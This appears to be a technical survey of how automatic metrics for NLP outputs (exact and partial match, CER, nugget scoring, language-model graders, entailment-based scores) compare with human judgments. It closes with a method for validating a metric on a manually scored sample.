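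The paper nevertheless recommends exact F1 over relaxed F1, which follows the type rule. It reports that, for a demanding user who accepts only the first two rows, exact F1 was 4.3% too low and relaxed F1 was 8.2% too high. These figures are hard to reconcile with the doctor's verdicts. A user who accepts 70% of the near misses should have a score about 70% of the way from exact to relaxed F1, but the reported errors place it only a third of the way. The paper does not explain the difference. The verdicts are more direct evidence, and they support the relaxed rule for this system.

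Nejadgholi and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide which near misses to accept. Its decisions differed from the doctor's on 17% of them. If we count the third row as accepted, a program that accepted every near miss would have differed from the doctor on only 9%. These results all come from one doctor and one system, so they do not show how much doctors differ from one another.

More recent work suggests that the most common kind of near miss varies with the system and the data. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), the language model Llama 3.1 8B most often erred by assigning the wrong type, which accounted for 38.2% of its errors. Such an answer gets credit under the exact-boundary rule but not under the type rule. By contrast, *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes 65.2% of errors on one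 medical dataset to names that only partly overlapped the gold label. About half of the boundary errors were within two tokens.

Small boundary errors can change the meaning of a span. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2024) lists near misses by OpenAI's GPT models, including "The University of Michigan" for "University of Michigan" and "Western Australia" for "Australia". It assumes that such a span is reasonable if its similarity to the gold label is above 0.5. Both examples add one word, but only "Western" changes the meaning, from a country to one of its states. The type rule would accept both, and researchers still use it to evaluate language models, for instance on historical texts in *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025).

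### Words or characters in speech transcripts

Word error rate (WER) is the usual metric for speech recognition. It is the number of words the system substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Character error rate (CER) makes the same calculation with characters, which gives partial credit within a word. Suppose the reference is "the ship left the harbour at dawn". One system writes "harbor" and another writes "hotel". Both have a WER of 1/7, or 14%, but their CERs are 3% and 18%.

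Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, tested which metric agrees better with readers. They transcribed English audiobook recordings with four systems and made 1,000 comparisons, each with a reference and two different transcripts. The 119 annotators chose the transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. They did not hear the audio and could not declare a tie.

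CER gave the better score to the transcript that people preferred in 86.3% of cases, and WER did so in 75.5%. The difference is far too large to be chance. It also matters for choosing a system, because CER and WER each ranked a different one of the four first. Part of WER's disadvantage may come from ties like the one between "harbor" and "hotel", where it gives both transcripts the same score.

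Both percentages cover only the clearer cases, the 481 of 1,000 comparisons on which the annotators were unanimous. Overall agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31, and annotators choosing at random would have been unanimous a quarter of the time. If CER did no better than chance on the other 519, it would match the majority in only about 67% of all comparisons.

Sharma and colleagues also tested metrics that compare meaning using a language model's embeddings. The best of these agreed with people slightly more often than CER did, but the difference was not significant, and Sharma and colleagues recommend CER as the default. That is reasonable for audiobooks, where many errors are probably misspellings or similar-sounding words. It is riskier where one letter can reverse the meaning. If a system writes "the patient is now allergic" for "the patient is not allergic", CER is under 4%,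 about the same as for "harbor".

### Matching the elements of a list

A list poses an extra problem, because a program has to decide which returned element to compare with which gold element. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, scored answers to 9,045 questions whose gold lists have three to ten elements. Their program works in three steps:

1. It splits both lists into elements and calculates the word overlap (ROUGE-1) between every returned element and every gold element.
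2. It pairs the elements so that the total overlap is as high as possible and no element is in more than one pair.
3. A model grader marks each pair as correct or incorrect. Returned elements without a partner count as incorrect.

The program then calculates precision and recall from the elements marked correct. One-to-one matching allows the elements to appear in any order and stops a system from earning credit twice by repeating one. In one example, a model had to list the four Academy Awards won by the film *All Quiet on the Western Front*. It named all four but wrongly added one for visual effects, which lowered precision to 4/5. Recall was still 1, and F1 was 0.89.

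People checked 3,313 returned elements from three models and found that word overlap had paired 99.7% of them with the right counterpart. Word overlap was less reliable for deciding whether an element was correct. A rule that accepted any pair with a ROUGE-1 of at least 0.5 agreed with people on 89.3% of elements (kappa 0.735), while the model grader agreed with them on 92.8% (kappa 0.793).

That is a good result for such a simple rule. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that list elements are mostly short names, dates and titles, which people rarely paraphrase. But the published figures imply that people accepted only about a quarter of the elements, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them about three quarters of the time. They also imply that the overlap rule accepted a little under a third, so its errors were mostly false acceptances.

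Such errors are easy to make when elements are short. If a system returned "Best Director" instead of "Best Cinematography", one of the two words would match, giving an F1 of 0.5, just enough to pass. The correct answer "NE Patriots" would fail against "New England Patriots", with an F1 of 0.4. Lowering the threshold to accept "NE Patriots" would also accept more wrong awards.

### Scoring a long answer by its facts

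A good answer to "What is the Cassini space probe?" can take many forms, so comparing it with a single reference answer makes little sense. In 2003, TREC began to score such answers by the facts they contain. For each question, an assessor listed facts, marked each one as "vital" or "okay", and then judged which facts each answer contained.

Lin and Demner-Fushman, in *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, give the scoring formula. Let $V$ be the number of vital facts on the list, $r$ the number of vital facts in the answer, $a$ the number of okay facts in the answer, and $l$ the answer's length in characters without spaces. Then

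$$R = \frac{r}{V}, \qquad P = \min\left(1, \frac{100(r+a)}{l}\right), \qquad F = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

Assessors had found they could not count every fact in an answer, so precision is calculated as a penalty for length. Each listed fact allows the system 100 characters. "Okay" facts add to this allowance but not to recall.

The Cassini list has eight vital and eight okay facts. Two passages from one system's response contain three vital and two okay facts in 402 characters. If they were the whole answer, recall would be 3/8, precision 1 and the score 0.40. Another 600 characters of irrelevant text would halve precision but lower the score only to 0.38, because the formula strongly favours recall. (The weights shown are those for 2004 and 2005. In 2003, recall counted for even more.)

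Lin and Demner-Fushman automated the assessor's decisions in a metric called Pourpre, first published in 2005. For each fact, Pourpre finds the passage that contains the largest share of the fact's words and uses that share as the credit. Requiring the words to be in the same passage reduces accidental matches. One Cassini passage mentions "a 32 kilogram plutonium fuel payload to power its seven year journey". It gets full credit for the fact "seven year journey", but only half for "32 kilograms plutonium powered", because "kilogram" and "power" don't exactly match "kilograms" and "powered". The human assessor gave full credit for both facts.

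Half credit can go to an acceptable answer or a wrong one. For the fact "Harlem civil rights leader", about the American activist Al Sharpton, a system wrote "New York civil rights activist". Two of the fact's four words match, and most readers would probably accept the answer. Another fact is that capsaicin relieves shingles pain. A system wrote that an epilepsy drug does, which also matches half of the fact's words but names the wrong medicine.

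These errors partly evened out over whole systems. Kendall's tau between Pourpre's ranking and the official one was 0.88 for 54 sets of answers in 2003, 0.83 for 63 in 2004 and 0.71 for 72 in 2005. The best version of ROUGE, applied to all the facts joined together, had a lower tau than Pourpre each year, at 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68. ROUGE did better than Pourpre in 2005 once the researchers had corrected typing errors and shorthand in the lists. Using ROUGE instead of Pourpre's word matching to score each fact separately made little difference. Lin and Demner-Fushman conclude that Pourpre's advantage came from scoring the facts separately and following the official formula.

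Giving rare words more weight did not improve the ranking, though it should help if some words matter more than others. Lin and Demner-Fushman explain that the facts already consisted mostly of informative words. Rarity is also a poor measure of how decisive a word is, since "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence but is among the most common words in English.

The lower correlation in 2005 was partly due to the official scoring. Some questions had only one vital fact, such as "First F16s built in 1974" for the F16 fighter, and an answer without it scored zero whatever else it contained. When Lin and Demner-Fushman counted every fact as vital, tau rose to 0.81. They also reassigned the vital and okay labels at random, keeping the assessors' other decisions, and the new rankings had an average tau of only 0.78 to 0.84 with the official ones. Pourpre's ranking differed from the official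 one about as much as these rankings did, so deciding which facts are vital can affect a ranking as much as deciding whether an answer contains them.

Pourpre's clearest failure was in 2005, when it gave low scores to the answers that assessors scored highest. A trained librarian had written these answers as part of an experiment. The librarian summarised the documents, while nearly all the systems copied sentences from them. Today's language models write more like the librarian, so Pourpre would probably score their answers too low as well.

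### Two labels or three

Newer benchmarks keep the list of required facts but use a model grader to check whether the answer contains each one. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Each requirement, or rubric, describes one piece of knowledge a report should cover. The grader labels it "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". "Partially satisfied" means the report covers a substantive part of the requirement but omits an essential detail.

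Ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 requirements across 12 reports. Two people labelled each requirement independently, with a kappa of 0.84, and a third settled disagreements. Huang and colleagues then compared three model graders with the final labels, once using all three labels and once after merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" for both people and graders. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

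| Grader | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

All three graders agreed more closely with people when using two labels, and Huang and colleagues adopted two labels for the benchmark. A partly covered requirement therefore earns no credit. The closer agreement is good evidence that two labels are more reliable, but it does not show that partial coverage deserves no credit.

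Merging two labels removes every disagreement between them and cannot create a new one. Suppose a person and a grader label 100 requirements and agree on 80. On eight, one says "satisfied" and the other "partially satisfied". On the remaining 12, one says "partially satisfied" and the other "not satisfied". The strict merger used in DRBench Pro, which counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", would raise agreement to 92%. A lenient merger, which counts it as "satisfied", would raise agreement to 88%. If the eight and the 12 were swapped, the lenient merger would give the higher agreement. These figures depend on which labels the grader confuses, so they don't measure how much a partly covered requirement is worth to a reader.

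The choice can still change a report's score considerably. If the person in this example labelled 50 requirements "satisfied" and 20 "partially satisfied", the report would score 50% under the strict merger, 60% with half credit and 70% under the lenient merger. To choose between these scores, researchers would have to ask readers how useful the partially satisfied requirements are, much as Nejadgholi and colleagues asked the doctor about "injury" and "injury of lung".

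## Language models as graders in place of string matching

Many benchmarks use a language model as a grader because it can usually recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the gold label. The grader judges whether the output is right from the question, the gold label and the output. Its instructions can be very short. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, instructs the grader to judge whether the output and the gold label are equivalent in meaning and to reply only "true" or "false".

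Researchers can test a model grader on the same human labels as exact match. It is normally much more lenient than exact match, though it can still be stricter than people. It helps most with rewordings, which caused about half of exact match's false rejections in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. It helps less when the gold label is wrong, because it is told to compare the output with that label.

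### Short answers

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight open models answer questions from four reading-comprehension benchmarks. They judged 1,288 of the answers by hand, eight for each of 161 questions. The average Pearson correlation with their verdicts was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1 with a pass mark of 0.5. The three model graders correlated more strongly, at 0.65 (Mistral 7B), 0.75 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.85 (Qwen 2.5 72B). Lowering the pass mark to 0.3 raised token F1's correlation only to 0.45.

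Two features of the sample favour the graders. Ho and colleagues drew 200 questions but dropped 39 because the gold label was wrong, and a grader that trusts the label is most likely to fail on those questions. The sample also seems to contain unusually few exact matches. None of Llama 3.1 70B's 161 answers matched a gold label, although exact match had accepted 61% of that model's answers on one of the benchmarks and 34% on another. Exact match would probably have agreed better with people on a random sample, but that would not explain the whole gap between it and the graders.

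The best grader did well on numbers (0.90) and poorly on occupations (0.35, on 72 answers). One question asked which profession two people shared, and the gold label was "actor". A model replied "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The human judge rejected it because it listed professions the two did not share, but the grader accepted it, as containment match would have.

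The choice of scoring rule also changed rankings. On the DROP benchmark, exact match gave Gemma 2 27B 45.6% and Llama 3.1 70B 34.2%. When the best grader checked the answers that exact match had rejected, Gemma's score rose to 75.3% and Llama's to 83.3%, which put Llama ahead.

Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026), in *VākQA*, ran a similar test in Telugu. Their benchmark uses spoken quiz questions, but they tested the metrics on 100 questions in written form. Four models answered each question, and five native speakers rated the 400 answers from 1 to 5. The language-model graders used the same scale.

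| Metric | Spearman's ρ | Average difference from people | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader | 0.86 | −0.28 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B as grader | 0.81 | +0.34 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B as grader | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B as grader | 0.57 | +0.31 | 0.87 |
| Token F1 | 0.49 | | |
| Exact match | 0.37 | | |

(The study also lists average errors of about −2.4 points for exact match and token F1. It appears to subtract ratings from 1 to 5 from scores between 0 and 1, so much of that error is only a difference in scale.)

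Gemini's figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because Akkiraju and colleagues revised the grading prompt until its scores correlated as well as possible with human ratings. Gemini's limits of agreement ran from −1.28 to +0.72, so it could easily mark a single answer a full point too low. It also scored poor answers too high and good ones too low, which makes the gap between a weak and a strong system look smaller than it is.

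A grader's strictness can depend on which model wrote the answers it grades. On the 400 rated answers, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.62 points higher than Gemini on average. Yet when Akkiraju and colleagues had both models grade 2,001 answers written by Gemini, Gemma scored 46% of them lower than Gemini did and only 21% higher. Gemini may have scored its own answers too generously, or Gemma may have marked down good answers with unfamiliar wording. In one case, Gemini gave 5 and Gemma gave 1 to the output "March 23", for which the gold label was "March twenty-three" in Telugu words.

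### Letters and numbers

When the answer is a letter or a number, a person hardly needs to interpret it, and the difficulty is mostly in finding it in the output. *EuroLLM-22B* tested this on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice. The fourth, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems with numerical answers. Three models answered all the questions, and their instructions were to finish with "the answer is" and the letter or number. One program looked for that pattern. Three model graders read the whole output, and the researchers averaged their verdicts. A human annotator compared each of the 1,200 answers with the gold label. These are the scores in per cent for GSM8K and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

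| Benchmark and model | Pattern extraction | Graders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 92.3 | 92 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 3 32B | 59 | 90.0 | 90 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 82 | 93.0 | 93 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 88.7 | 89 |
| MMLU, Qwen 3 32B | 79 | 84.0 | 85 |
| MMLU, Gemma 3 27B | 80 | 80.0 | 80 |

On MMLU, Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen under pattern extraction but five points lower when people graded the answers. Pattern extraction favoured Gemma because it followed the formatting instructions more closely, while the other models often put the answer in bold, italics or a box.

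All of pattern extraction's errors were false rejections. It rejected 128 answers that the annotator accepted, 77 of them on GSM8K. This follows from the published correlations, which in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark equal the value they would have if pattern extraction never accepted an answer that the annotator rejected. A better extraction program could in principle have recovered these answers without a model grader.

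When a model kept to the format, string matching was at least as good as the graders. Pattern extraction agreed with the annotator on all of Gemma's multiple-choice answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the graders gave Gemma 61% when the correct score was 59%.

The GSM8K result is strong evidence for using a language model as a grader instead of a fragile string pattern, but it provides little evidence about harder mathematics. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, which can be written in only a few ways. Harder problems can have algebraic expressions as answers, and a grader would have to do some mathematics to recognise their many equivalent forms.

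### Clinical answers and physicians

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of correct answers being worded differently, but they test whether a model can recognise an answer rather than produce one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which medical models scored 39% lower when the answer options were removed. The paper's benchmark has 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from German medical flashcards, each with answers from five models. Ten physicians judged the answers to 200 of the questions, and at least two judged the answers to each of the others.

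Exact match without normalisation would have scored all five models at zero on 3,040 of the questions, because none of them reproduced the gold label word for word. On those same questions, physicians accepted 59% of the answers from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 16% of those from the worst, Gemma 3 4B.

Nine models then graded all the answers by the same criteria as the physicians. On the 200 shared questions, the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. For a human baseline, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. The best grader was therefore about as reliable as one physician. The other models were clearly worse, with kappas from 0.327 to 0.616. Combining graders hardly helped, as the best majority vote of five reached 0.695.

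Physicians could also abstain, and the median physician did so on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model graders abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A benchmark that relies on such a grader will therefore include verdicts on answers that a specialist would decline to judge.

### Do graders favour their own answers?

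A grader that favours one system can rank systems in the wrong order. Philipp and colleagues compared each grader's verdicts on its own answers with the average verdict of graders from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five models that had written answers graded their own more favourably than the other graders did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The largest of these differences exceeds the 9.4-point gap between the two best models on the benchmark, which physicians scored at 66.0% and 56.6%.

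This comparison doesn't isolate self-preference, because a grader that is lenient towards every model would also show a positive difference. Subtracting each grader's leniency towards unrelated models would separate the two effects.

Ho and colleagues used a narrower measure and found much less self-preference. They counted the cases where a model accepted its own answer but all six other graders rejected it. These made up 5.8% of the answers without an exact match for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 1% for the three other models tested. The measure misses cases where another grader makes the same mistake, so it probably understates the problem. Using a grader from another model family is a simple precaution in any case.

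### When string matching agrees better with people

In Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, a simple string rule did better than several graders. The test used ASQA, a benchmark of ambiguous questions that need a paragraph-length answer covering several short ones. What the study calls exact match looks for the short gold answers inside the paragraph, so it is really a containment match. People rated 343 answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness. These are the overall Spearman correlations with their ratings:

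| Metric | Correlation on ASQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as grader, detailed instructions | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o as grader | 0.42 |
| Containment of the short gold answers | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 as grader | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 as grader | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 |

With 343 answers, the 95% interval for containment runs from about 0.32 to 0.50, so its lead over Claude and Gemini could partly be chance. The result still shows that a grader is not automatically better than a string rule. ASQA suits containment because people had already broken each question into short facts that a good answer has to mention.

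The graders also used their scale poorly. Most of GPT-4o's scores were around 3 out of 5, while most human ratings were around 5. Xian and colleagues found that short prompts produced more high scores than long ones, and that graders rarely gave long answers a low score, although people did. Detailed instructions improved GPT-4o's agreement more than switching graders did.

The best metric depended on the type of question. On WikiEval, which asks factual questions about Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.56 and the GPT-4 grader had 0.51, or 0.49 when given detailed instructions. On ANTIQUE, which has open questions from a public forum, the grader reached 0.83 and ROUGE-L fell to −0.08. A forum question about someone's experience has no fixed set of words that a good answer must contain.

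Containment also did well on short answers in *SMILE* (Kendre, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Four of the researchers rated 25 answers from each of nine benchmarks of text, image and video questions. Overall, containment had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with their ratings, and GPT-4o had 0.68. But on the three text benchmarks, containment had the higher correlation on two (0.68 against 0.29, and 0.89 against 0.76) and was about level on the third. With only 25 answers per benchmark, a few verdicts can produce differences like these.

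Kendre and colleagues also describe one case where GPT-4o got a simple comparison wrong and another where it accepted a wrong answer that included an impressive-looking table. String rules don't give credit for impressive presentation, and their errors are easier to predict. Language-model graders can also lose their advantage over string rules when the aim is only to rank systems, as they did in the study by Thakur and colleagues.

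### Correlation first, then agreement

*Judge's Verdict* tested 54 candidate graders, first for correlation with human scores and then for agreement. The graders and three human annotators compared 1,994 outputs from six question-answering collections with the gold label and scored them as wrong, partly right or right. Only 36 graders reached the required correlation of 0.80 with the average human score.

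The second test compares each grader's kappa with the average kappa between human annotators, which was 0.801. A grader passes if its kappa is no more than one standard deviation below that average, and 27 of the 36 did. GPT-4o failed with a kappa of 0.73, despite a correlation of 0.82. It ordered the outputs roughly as people did but didn't give them the same scores. Size mattered little among the larger models. Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.790, and the 70B version had 0.798.

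The exact number of passes is only a rough guide, and the kappas are more useful than the pass mark for choosing a grader. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. It also varies slightly with the grader under test, which is why Qwen 2.5 32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 and Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754. With a limit of 1.96 standard deviations instead of one, 33 graders would have passed.

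In *Judge's Verdict*, four of the 54 graders agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. The paper leaves open whether these four are more reliable than a single person or just ignore subtleties on which people reasonably differ. The study did not test any string-matching rule, so it cannot show how many of the graders improve on one.

### String match first, grader second

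The simplest mixed design accepts every exact match and sends only the remaining outputs to a grader. Ho and colleagues recommend it because it gave almost the same scores as grading every output. The design also prevents the grader from rejecting an answer identical to the gold label, and it saves money. In the *EuroLLM-22B* sample, pattern extraction would have scored 757 of the 1,200 answers without error and left 443 for the graders.

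If exact matches skip the grader, the amount of grading avoided depends on how the systems word their answers. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, only 7% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers were exact matches, so the grader would still have to grade the other 93%.

Like the rescue pass that Noever and McKee describe, this design can remove only false rejections, so the first rule should almost never accept a wrong answer. Exact match usually meets that requirement if the gold labels are sound. Containment is riskier as the first rule because the wrong answers it accepts would never reach the grader.

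### An entailment model with a containment flag

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, replaced the grader with a much smaller entailment model, which estimates the probability that the output implies the gold label. Testing for implication in this direction allows the output to contain extra detail. They combined that probability with a flag that is 1 if the gold label appears in the output and 0 otherwise, and learned the two weights from separate data.

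They tested the combination on 3,000 answers from five models to questions from five benchmarks, with a majority vote of three annotators as the human verdict. Their published accuracy, F1 and correlation figures make it possible to work out roughly how many errors of each kind a metric made:

| Metric | Accuracy | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1, pass mark 0.5 | 28.5% | 2,145 | 0 |
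| Entailment model | 83.6% | 415 | 75 |
| Entailment model with containment flag | 84.5% | 370 | 95 |
| GPT-4o as grader | 83.6% | 390 | 105 |

(The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9%, which does not appear in its main results.)

People accepted about 2,190 of the answers, but token F1 marked only about 40 of those correct because most of the models wrote full sentences. The entailment model marked most of the rest correct. Adding the containment flag removed about 45 more false rejections, typically where the correct answer was inside a long reply, but added about 20 false acceptances. The combination beat GPT-4o by only 27 answers in 3,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, matching a far larger model is useful for anyone who has to score outputs often.

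GPT-4o was strict in this test, wrongly rejecting nearly four times as many answers as it wrongly accepted. It had to reply with a single digit and could not reason first. Under the same restriction, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people no better than chance, which Balamurali and Cheng attribute to the missing reasoning step. A prompt that works for one grader can therefore fail with another.

### A weighted lexical and semantic score

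SMILE, the metric that Kendre and colleagues propose, gives each output a graded score. A small language model first turns the gold label into a full sentence. For the question "What is the Conversion Rate for Event?" and the gold label "8", it writes "The conversion rate of an event is 8". The metric then combines three numbers between 0 and 1. $S$ is the similarity in meaning between the output and that sentence, $C$ is 1 if the output contains the gold label and 0 if not, and $K$ is the similarity between the gold label and the closest phrase in the output. Leaving out a constant factor, the score is

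$$wS + (1 - w)\,\frac{C + K}{2}$$

with $w$ set to 0.3. The sentence similarity is meant to reduce false rejections of long answers, and $K$ is meant to do the same for synonyms, such as "kitten" for "cat". The containment term guards against outputs that are on the right subject but give the wrong answer.

On the 225 rated answers, using only the original gold labels, SMILE's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, and GPT-4o's had 0.68. Rewriting the gold labels as full sentences raised the correlations to 0.79 for SMILE and 0.78 for GPT-4o, almost closing the gap. On the much larger set of answers from Wang and colleagues, both had a correlation of 0.82.

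Applied as published, the formula ranks every output that contains the gold label as a complete phrase above every output that does not. An output that contains it scores at least 0.70, because $C$ and $K$ are both 1, while any other output scores at most 0.65, however good the paraphrase. If the gold label is "Edward Hopper", the output "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" would score higher than any correct paraphrase, and any pass mark low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the denial. A value of $w$ above one third would make the correct order possible, and Kendre and colleagues found that agreement with people stayed fairly stable for values up to one half.

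## How to validate a metric on a manually scored sample and correct its scores

How well a metric agrees with people depends on the benchmark, the systems and sometimes the prompt, so a good result in someone else's study is weak evidence that the metric will work on new data. Researchers can check the agreement on their own data with a validation sample, a set of outputs that both the metric and people have scored. The sample also shows how far the metric's average score is from the human average, so researchers can correct for the difference.

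### The decision and the question

The researcher should first state what the metric will be used for, such as choosing between two systems, publishing an average or finding a system's wrong answers. Each use requires a different kind of agreement with the manual scores, so what counts as passing depends on the use.

The decision determines which question the scorers should answer. "Does this answer mean the same as the gold label?" and "Is this answer true?" lead to different verdicts when the label is out of date. The instructions also need rules for awkward cases, such as hedged answers, answers that list several candidates, and answers that are right by accident. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, found five answers of the last kind. Their model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that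 happened to contain the reference answer. The automatic grader accepted all five under the benchmark's marking rules, but two human graders rejected them. A trial on 20 or 30 outputs from outside the sample can reveal such cases in time to write rules for them.

### Which outputs to score

The sample should cover every system the metric will score, because a metric can be stricter with one than with another. If there are too many systems, it should at least cover every style of answer, from copied phrases to long replies with reasoning. For a partial-match metric, it should also cover the whole range of scores, including those near the pass mark, where errors are most likely.

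People also have to score outputs that the metric accepted, because checking only the rejections can't reveal false acceptances. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 questions about tiny details in crowded images, such as the writing on a distant sign. A program accepts exact matches, and the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the other answers. Three human reviewers checked 1,800 answers that this procedure had scored. They accepted three of the 949 answers it had marked wrong and rejected 61 of the 851 it had marked right. The scores were therefore 3.2 percentage points too high, whereas a check of the rejections alone would have suggested that they were 0.2 points too low.

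Researchers should sample at random within each group of outputs. They can sample more heavily from one group, but then they have to weight the results by each group's share of all outputs. Suppose a metric accepts 90% of all outputs, and a researcher draws 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. Human scorers accept 95 of the outputs the metric accepted and 40 of those it rejected. The unweighted manual score is 67.5%, but the correct estimate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 89.5%.

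Outputs picked because they look suspicious are useful for finding faults, but they should be left out of the estimate of how common faults are. Knight and colleagues gave their graders 100 randomly chosen requests mixed with others that were unresolved or especially important to the result. The human verdicts agreed with the automatic ones in 92 of 99 clear cases in the random sample and in 14 of 21 clear cases among the rest. Pooling the two groups would have lowered kappa from 0.805 to 0.705.

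### Blind scoring by more than one person

Scorers should see the outputs in random order, without the system's name or the metric's score. Someone who knows that the metric marked an answer correct may look for reasons to agree, which makes the metric look better than it is. Patel and colleagues' annotators avoided this by grading business-school answers before they saw any automatic score.

At least two people should independently score some of the same outputs, because their agreement with each other is the standard for the metric. In the study by Knight and colleagues, the two graders gave the same verdict in 92.7% of clear cases in the random sample. After they discussed their differences, their settled verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 92.9% of the time, which might look like a weakness of the automatic grader if the graders' agreement with each other were not reported. A hundred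 shared outputs are enough for a rough comparison, with a 95% interval for the graders' agreement of about 86% to 96%.

### A pass mark that cannot move

Before anyone scores the sample, the researcher should write down the pass mark and what they will do if the metric misses it. A researcher who sets the pass mark afterwards can too easily choose one that their preferred metric meets. In *Judge's Verdict*, for example, a wider limit would have raised the number of passing graders from 27 to 33.

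*Not One Belief*, for example, kept to such a rule. The study tested which follow-up messages make a model correct a wrong answer, and it registered containment match as its main metric, along with its pass marks, before generating the answers. A model grader also scored every answer but fell short of the accuracy the plan required, so containment match remained the main metric and the paper reports the other scores beside it.

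The choice of metric mattered for one result. The paper claimed that messages without an answer in them rarely repair an error, and the plan counted a repair rate of 15% or more as evidence against this claim. For one such message to Llama 3 8B, the rate was 15 of 160 (9.4%) under containment, but 24 of 160 (exactly 15%) when a model read the answers. Nine of those 24 answers had already been correct under the model's labels, so a fairer count was 15 of 149 (10.1%). Keeping to the plan stopped the results from influencing the choice of metric, and readers can see where another choice would have changed the verdict. Containment was still inaccurate, since it gave Mistral credit for answers that it repeated only to reject.

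Some metrics also need a threshold, such as the minimum token F1 for an answer to pass. The researcher should choose it on one part of the sample and measure agreement on the rest. If the researcher tries 20 thresholds and reports the best result on the same outputs, that result is partly luck. All answers to one question should go into the same part, because they tend to share errors. In the study by Knight and colleagues, a single question accounted for five of the disagreements between people and the automatic grader.

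### How many outputs to score

If the metric's error rate is about $q$, the 95% interval from $n$ independent outputs extends about $1.96\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$ on either side. To estimate the rate within three points, the researcher sets this equal to 0.03 and solves for $n$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, q(1-q)}{0.03^2}$$

| Expected error rate | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 203 |
| 10% | 385 |
| 20% | 683 |
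| 50% | 1,068 |

These sample sizes are enough to estimate the share of all outputs on which the metric and people disagree. Estimating the two error rates separately takes a larger sample, because false rejections occur only among acceptable outputs and false acceptances only among unacceptable ones. Suppose people accept 70% of the outputs and each error rate is about 10%. Finding 385 acceptable outputs then takes a sample of 550, which also contains about 165 unacceptable outputs. Those 165 are enough to estimate the rate of false acceptances only to within 4.6 points. Estimating separate rates for ten systems would take ten such samples.

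The formula assumes that outputs are independent, but several systems' answers to the same question are not. Scoring answers to new questions therefore gives more information than scoring extra answers to old ones, and a bootstrap interval should resample whole questions. The formula also fails when the metric makes no errors in the sample, because it then gives an interval of zero width. In that case, the upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$, or about 3% for a sample of 100 outputs.

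### Bias behind 96% agreement

The six runs in the audit by Chen, Liu and colleagues had 300 answers each. Taken together, they give this two-by-two table:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grading marks right | 790 | 61 | 851 |
| Automatic grading marks wrong | 3 | 946 | 949 |
| Total | 793 | 1,007 | 1,800 |

Agreement is 1,736/1,800, or 96.4%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.503, so kappa is (0.964 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503), or 0.93. The grader is excellent by either measure. It rejected 3 of the 793 acceptable answers, a false-rejection rate of 0.4%, and accepted 61 of the 1,007 unacceptable ones, a false-acceptance rate of 6.1%. In one false acceptance, the gold label for an object in a picture was "Cat" and the model had answered "A Hello Kitty doll".

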